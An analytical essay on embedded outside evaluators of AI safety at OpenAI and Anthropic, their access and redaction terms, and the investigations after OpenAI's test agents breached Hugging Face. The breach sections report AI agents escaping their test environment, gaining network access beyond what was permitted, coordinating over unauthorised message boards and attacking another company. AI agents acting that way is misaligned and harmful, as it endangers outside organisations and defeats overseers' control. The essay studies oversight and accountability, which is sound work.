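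The rule about unlisted employees probably does more damage. People who seek out an assessor are likely to have something to tell her, and at Wells Fargo and Stafford Hospital, employees like these knew about misconduct or poor care long before the authorities acted. An OpenAI employee who approached an assessor would have to accept that the company would find out before the conversation really began. Some would go ahead anyway, but they would tend to be the boldest or those about to leave.

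OpenAI has replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the list. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason for some control, because METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a careless conversation could reveal one company's trade secrets to the other. A list of approved contacts reduces that risk. A confidentiality agreement that let assessors talk to anyone but restricted what they could repeat would also reduce it, while giving OpenAI less influence over what they heard.

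The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's general description of the programme mentions discussions with staff, so the terms may differ between organisations.

Old messages are some of the best evidence of norms, because people wrote them without an outsider in mind. An evaluator could read the messages from the week before a release to see whether anyone raised a doubt, how long an answer took, and whether that person raised another doubt the next time. Homewood and colleagues warned that staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may take sensitive conversations elsewhere, so an evaluator might learn most from messages sent before anyone announced the evaluation. Messages also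 contain medical news, gossip and customers' secrets, so a company has good reason to limit access and could let the evaluator search only the channels about a particular release.

At Anthropic, METR's access resembles that of the company's risk assessment teams, so whether METR can see what a product manager wrote to an engineer depends partly on whether those teams can. Anthropic's encouragement to talk freely is a better starting point than a list, but employees have to trust that a candid remark won't reach a manager. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A promise of privacy would matter most to an employee with a complaint about Anthropic itself rather than one of its models.

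Some critics think OpenAI has abandoned its promise of "employee-like access". One is Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for two outside evaluators before OpenAI dismissed him. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak has a personal dispute with the company, but he knows what evaluators had to ask for. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied to such complaints that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both may be right, because deep access to a model doesn't necessarily include much access to the people who built it.

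### What employees' words can be used for

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement of the rule.

This rule works reasonably well for technical facts. If an engineer mentions that a training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo can check the training records. OpenAI can also correct an engineer who has confused two runs. Without a rule like this, a published report could rest on a misunderstanding or one person's grudge.

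But suppose the engineer says that people on her team stop raising doubts in the last week before a release. Training records can't confirm this, and a lack of recorded objections could also mean that nobody had doubts. Without internal messages, Apollo's other main source would be more employees, whose statements fall under the same rule. OpenAI would have to formally attest that its staff were afraid to speak. The company's lawyers would probably advise against it, and its managers might believe the claim was untrue.

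Much depends on whether matching accounts from ten employees would count as independent proof. Dutch bank supervisors corroborate findings with different kinds of evidence, and the bank has no say in whether that evidence is good enough. Requiring several consistent accounts and giving OpenAI a chance to respond would protect the company from rumours without giving it so much influence over evidence about its culture.

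Apollo's right to report a refusal has some value. If OpenAI declined to attest to five statements about how staff make decisions, readers would learn that Apollo had heard something it couldn't publish. But they wouldn't know whether it was serious, and an evaluator who described the refusals in detail might reveal who spoke to her.

### What redactions can remove

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without seeing enough evidence to judge whether the finding is sound.

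METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

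For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The two sets of terms may apply to different work, but someone who had read only the October announcement would not have expected most of the key evidence to be missing from a METR report.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company accelerates its research are useful to competitors and could worsen the race that safety campaigners want to slow. But the redactions make METR's judgement hard to check, because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. This problem would be at least as bad for evidence about culture. If the minutes of a release meeting record "no concerns", it may mean that everyone had checked carefully or that everyone wanted the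 meeting to end, and readers would need the surrounding detail to tell which.

Secrecy also weakens an embedded evaluator more than it weakens a bank examiner. The examiner's findings are secret too, but her agency can fine the bank or order changes. METR can do neither, so its main source of influence over an unwilling company is what it can tell the public.

### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo's assessment is built around four claims about OpenAI's models: training did not give them an incentive to subvert human control, demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Ahmad also referred to claims when defending the programme for OpenAI, saying the company was giving access to what mattered most "for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

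This approach has several advantages. A single training record showing that deception was rewarded counts against the claim about training, whereas a verdict that a whole company is "safe" is almost impossible to disprove. Readers know in advance what the evaluator is looking for, and another evaluator with the same access could repeat the work. The company can't compensate for a bad result by showing the evaluator an excellent policy on something else. A team of six might also finish in four months, but not if it had to investigate everything OpenAI does.

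However, someone has to choose which claims to test, and anything outside them can go unexamined. PwC tested the assertions Facebook's managers had made about privacy and approved the programme while data was leaving through an app. Apollo's four claims are much more demanding, but they concern the models, so Apollo could confirm all of them at a company where staff were afraid to delay a launch.

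The evaluators' claims about models also depend partly on company culture. To find out whether models have misbehaved during internal use, an evaluator relies on automated monitoring and on employees who report odd incidents. Suppose the automated systems missed three attempts at misbehavior, but employees saw all three. If employees report half of what they see, there is about a 13% chance that the evaluator will find no reports. If they report only a tenth, the chance is about 73%. An evaluator who finds no reports therefore needs to know the company's norms about reporting.

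Claim-based evaluation could cover norms more directly if someone wrote suitable claims. A company might claim that everyone who objected to a release in the past year got an answer, before the release, from someone with the authority to stop it. An evaluator could check this against messages, release records and private interviews, and one clear exception would disprove it. This check would still miss people who had doubts but never objected. To find them, the evaluator could ask a random sample of staff to describe the last doubt they kept to themselves.

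Evaluators also need enough access to test narrow claims properly. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had earlier described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights, so it seems to have accepted terms it thought inadequate in the hope of getting better ones.

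### Who pays, and who gets chosen

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

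Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition about other business. The previous year it had agreed to a multiyear partnership with Anthropic to deploy AI at other companies and to train 30,000 people to use Anthropic's Claude models. In March 2026 it announced a security product powered by Claude. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture also expected its work with AI partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the coming year. Even if its evaluation fee does not depend on the findings, a report that Anthropic was careless about safety could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to its clients.

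Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Otherwise it may have had to wait for a public fund that didn't exist. The letter's minimum conditions don't rule out direct payment. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also presented the agreement as non-exclusive, with Accenture free to evaluate other developers and Anthropic free to bring in other evaluators. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fee, but no less dependent on fees from the AI industry as a whole.

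METR doesn't have this commercial problem. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could affect an evaluator in ways a budget doesn't show, by making her slower to suspect people she knows but also by helping her get honest answers.

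The open letter's minimum conditions cover ownership, business and payment, but an evaluator can also depend on a company for access, as METR admitted in its report on the four developers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and one who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back, whereas bank examiners don't need an invitation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aimed to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help, for example by providing money or protecting evaluators' access and independence. A legal right to return would help an evaluator studying culture more than a larger grant would.

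Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its arrangement with OpenAI looked a lot like contract work. Such work can still make models safer without telling the public much about OpenAI.

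### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thought METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, incident reports and test results while also designing its own tests. The New York Fed's teams of resident examiners were bigger, with 12 to 40 people for each of the largest firms. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more enthusiastic and said companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily.

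Krell is right about a full audit, but six people could learn a fair amount about culture if that were their job. If each spent one day a week on three interviews, they would complete 216 in 12 weeks. That is about twice as many individual interviews as the inquiry into Commonwealth Bank conducted, though the inquiry also used a large survey and focus groups. The Dutch central bank started its programme with only about ten people. METR would have to take a fifth of its working time at Anthropic away from testing models to do the interviews.

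The team would also need different skills. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in testing frontier models and in how those tests go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Few such experts have been trained to interview a nervous employee or notice who defers to whom in a meeting. The Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists for that purpose. But a psychologist might not realise that an engineer's casual explanation of a test result was nonsense, so a sensible team would probably include both kinds of expertise.

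Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. The different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI make comparison harder still. If METR reported more problems at Anthropic than Apollo did at OpenAI, Anthropic might be less safe, or its staff might have been freer to talk.

### What the evaluators had reported by December 2026

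METR's 2026 publications on Anthropic and OpenAI covered individual models, systems for monitoring agents, sections of Anthropic's risk reports and the speed of AI research. Apollo had yet to publish its two reports in early December. No embedded evaluator at either company appears to have published a finding about safety culture by then, which is unsurprising because the announced assignments were mostly about models.

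Some of what METR published bears slightly on safety culture. METR reported that Anthropic's own researchers shared its uncertainty about how to combine the evidence on accelerating research. This suggests that they were willing to admit doubt to an outsider, at least about a technical question. It is weaker evidence about whether they would admit that a manager had ignored them.

The negotiations over access are evidence too, because they show how each company responds when scrutiny could harm its interests. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had later become more open. OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access, but Transluce said its pilot there didn't provide it. An assessor should be careful with this evidence, because the lawyers who negotiate a contract may know little about how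 engineers treat a colleague's doubts, and because companies have real secrets to protect.

The bluntest public statement about culture at either company that autumn came from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rather than from an evaluator working inside. In November, he sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. OpenAI can contest the allegation in court. Unlike an embedded evaluator, Bonta can seek court orders compelling the company to produce documents and its employees to testify.

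## The Hugging Face breach and what came out afterwards

Bonta's suit arose from a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

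Investigators, unlike auditors, start with a known failure and ask who could have prevented it. They can examine judgement more easily because they can ask a particular person about a particular decision. After the breach, outsiders learned something about how OpenAI's staff worked from two reports in August, three dismissed employees in October and California's allegations in November.

### What the outside investigators could ask

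Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were due to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It received some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, far too many to read in that time, so it had other AI agents analyse most of them. The analysing agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

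OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. None was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

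The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. The investigators asked about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. Someone studying safety culture could have asked the same researchers when they first saw something odd and whom they told. Several researchers mentioned that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether they knew this in May or learned it after the breach.

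OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR said that, apart from omissions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It also admitted worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected its judgement during drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

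METR had published a more ambitious plan for such investigations the day before it agreed these terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. It could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine transcripts and training conditions and interview employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse.

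Even the full plan was mainly a way to explain the agents' behavior. But people at OpenAI chose the training conditions and the remedies, so an investigator who looked into those choices deeply enough would probably have examined the staff's decisions too.

### What OpenAI recorded about its own decisions

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists it at 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation. Most of OpenAI's report is technical, but it also includes a few moments when employees noticed something wrong.

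| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not recorded | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | Responders followed up an alert and found agents using a shared software store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Who gave this advice, and how dangerous they thought the agents were |
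| 5 to 6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, tightened access and told its maker about the flaw | Why the leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board or see its significance |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Resumed the hacking tests | Who approved this, and whether anyone objected |

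The agents began working their way to Hugging Face the next day. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

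The most informative detail for an assessor is that responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders of incident response apparently still didn't appreciate it. The responders may have thought it was unimportant, or recorded it somewhere that nobody looked. They may also have been reluctant to interrupt a test that colleagues needed. The timeline fits all three explanations, which would imply quite different things about OpenAI's culture. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees.

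METR couldn't fill this gap. The events of May fell outside the period its review covered. That period included 27 June, but almost all the data METR reviewed came from 7 July or later.

Some of the missing explanations may exist but not be public. OpenAI (2026) says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, so the committee's members may have heard them. Outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, also helped OpenAI's lawyers, so some of the experts' work may be legally privileged.

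### California's allegations

A coalition of state attorneys general first asked OpenAI to be more transparent, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened a formal investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena and sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

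The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta's office claims the company kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them.

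Bonta called the breach the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth first. Press accounts of the complaint mention incidents and public assurances, but no internal email or testimony showing that anyone at OpenAI chose speed over safety. The state may have had little such evidence to cite. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), relaying a report by CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. If so, the state inferred the culture from its results, having seen little of how people inside the company talked.

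The suit cites OpenAI's report to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A careless company could have that many incidents, but so could one that runs a very large number of tests and records every failure. A company that kept no records would have had no count to report. To interpret the figure, an investigator would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and what its staff did after each incident.

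OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the misbehaviour. In Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he adds that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems from supposedly sealed tests. If companies with different cultures have similar failures, culture is less likely to be the main cause, but companies racing each other may share the habit of putting speed first.

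Pusateri also cited the independent report that OpenAI had commissioned from METR. The report is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders study its agents. It is hardly an answer to an allegation about safeguards and culture, because the agreed terms excluded safeguards and none of the questions was about culture.

### What a court can compel

If the suit goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and sworn testimony, and a judge can punish a refusal. No auditor has that power. The person who advised on 27 June that the test could continue might have to explain that advice. Bonta could also question people who have left the company and may be freer to criticise it.

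Testimony has its own weaknesses as evidence about culture. The state's lawyers will look for answers that help them win, and OpenAI's lawyers will prepare its witnesses to say as little as possible. OpenAI can withhold legally privileged material, and a judge may keep trade secrets out of public view. The two sides could also settle before most of the evidence becomes public. Even a full trial might not resolve the question of culture, since the court could find that OpenAI misled consumers without deciding why its staff behaved as they did. Carmen Segarra's case against the New York Fed similarly ended without a ruling on whether the Fed had retaliated against her.

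The state wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits from misconduct. It also wants a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe up to $200,000 each, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each consumer OpenAI had misled as a violation. An order that specified who must review an escape and who could restart the tests would probably change more than a fine would. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the suit.

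### Three dismissals

About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.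 He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said publicly that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, relays the company's further claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI didn't publish details, perhaps to protect the employees' privacy or its own position in a lawsuit, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

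Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator constantly has to decide what she may tell the evaluator, and Korbak could have broken a rule while doing what he thought OpenAI wanted. An investigator with access could read the rule and see whether OpenAI had explained it. She could also compare these cases with OpenAI's treatment of employees who mishandled similar information when dealing with investors or business partners. If OpenAI had only warned those employees, the explanation about policy would look much weaker.

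According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is second-hand testimony from someone with a grievance. But staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because an engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

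There is also some evidence of openness before the dismissals. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. An assessor who interviewed him that week would have recorded that he felt free to criticize the company, but a month later he would have told her the opposite.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report only to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

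Outside evaluators are not on this list. A safety researcher at OpenAI who told Bonta's office about a grave danger would therefore have clearer protection than one who told METR the same thing. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify, but he would have to show that they concerned the kind of danger the law describes and that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

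California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking. Much of what an assessor of culture wants to hear about falls outside both laws. For example, it is legal for a manager to show impatience when someone raises a doubt, or for a team to put off discussing a strange result until after the launch. An employee who describes such things to an evaluator relies mostly on the employer's goodwill, and an OpenAI employee may also need the company's involvement under its November terms.

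Legislators could add certain evaluators to the list of people staff may safely tell. They would first have to define who counts as an evaluator, since a company has good reason not to let employees give secrets to anyone who claims the title. California has started to define this for other purposes. CNBC reports that its governor recently signed bills creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

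### Drift without bad intentions

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew what it was doing. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, offer a less sinister explanation of how AI developers could fail. They apply Diane Vaughan's idea that people come to treat an anomaly as routine when it keeps causing no disaster. From the *Challenger* launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw four mechanisms:

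- **Production pressure:** people who want to delay have to prove that going ahead is dangerous, when it should be the other way round.
- **False assurance from prior success:** each uneventful launch makes the next one seem safer.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work into teams and ranks keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators come to rely on the companies they are supposed to check.

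OpenAI's timeline fits some of this. Information about the message board stayed with the responders, as structural secrecy would predict. OpenAI also described cheating by models as a common problem in training and tests, so agents passing notes may have seemed like another example. But its staff didn't treat the compromise they found in July as routine. They took the software store offline the same day, although the tests resumed two days later.

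The best remedy depends on whether Bonta's explanation or this one is closer to the truth. If managers knew the tests were dangerous and chose to continue, penalties might deter them. If the on-call staff sincerely thought the agents were harmless, OpenAI would do better to change who reviews such alerts and what counts as a reason to stop. The published timeline can't settle which explanation is more accurate, but messages from 27 June could help.

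Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not conclusive. They chose three disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so the cases show how drift can happen but not how often it ends in disaster. The evidence they cite about AI developers, such as resignations and revisions to safety policies, could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

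They propose a partial test that needs only public documents. They expect a company that is learning to change its safety framework after new information about safety, and one that is drifting to loosen its rules after competitors' launches. An auditor could date each change and check which pattern it fits, though in a fast-moving industry a rival's launch and a new safety finding may easily come in the same week.

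### An accident investigator for AI

Barkett and colleagues want AI to have something like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes independently of the aviation regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. They also recommend an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting problems, modelled on one that pilots use. After the breach, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also called for access like the NTSB's, required by law if companies refused.

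A body with a legal right to investigate could have asked about the May sightings and the June advice even if OpenAI didn't want it to. It also wouldn't have had to worry, as METR did, about discouraging the next invitation. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to be guarded with the NTSB than Meta had after the FTC used the findings of Meta's privacy assessor against the company.

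The comparison with aviation is imperfect because airliner crashes quickly become public. AI developers have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them, according to Reuters. An investigating body would therefore need a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly. It would also need people who understand frontier models, few of whom work outside the companies. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

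### Learning from incidents before a disaster

All three routes produced their evidence only after the Hugging Face break-in, which is a serious limitation when the worst possible accident might be irreversible. But if an agent's escape from its permitted tools on 27 June had been enough to trigger an independent investigation, that investigation could have started two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach was also small compared with the disasters that AI developers worry about. The agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, so investigating it was closer to investigating a near miss.

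Reviews of dramatic failures, like reviews of failed banks, also give a distorted picture of ordinary practice. An investigator could get a fairer picture by randomly sampling the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported. If there were exactly 80, and staff had responded well to all 20 in her sample, she could be 95% confident that they had mishandled no more than nine of the 80. What happened on 27 June would then look more like an exception. If she found poor responses in half the sample, OpenAI would have trouble blaming one unlucky decision. She would still miss incidents that nobody had noticed or reported.

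Hindsight is harder to remove. Critics can exaggerate how obvious the danger was, and a company can dismiss criticism as hindsight to excuse ignoring what its staff already knew. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating through a system they were supposed to use only for software, and that the agents had used it to get further into the network. The responders didn't know that agents would attack another company in July.

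An investigator could separate these by showing experienced responders at other companies the June alert and a dozen similar ones, without saying what happened next, and asking which tests they would have stopped. She might have to disguise some details, because news of the breach has made the June alert easy to recognise. If most of the responders would also have let that test run, the fault would lie less with the person on call at OpenAI than with what the industry had come to regard as normal.
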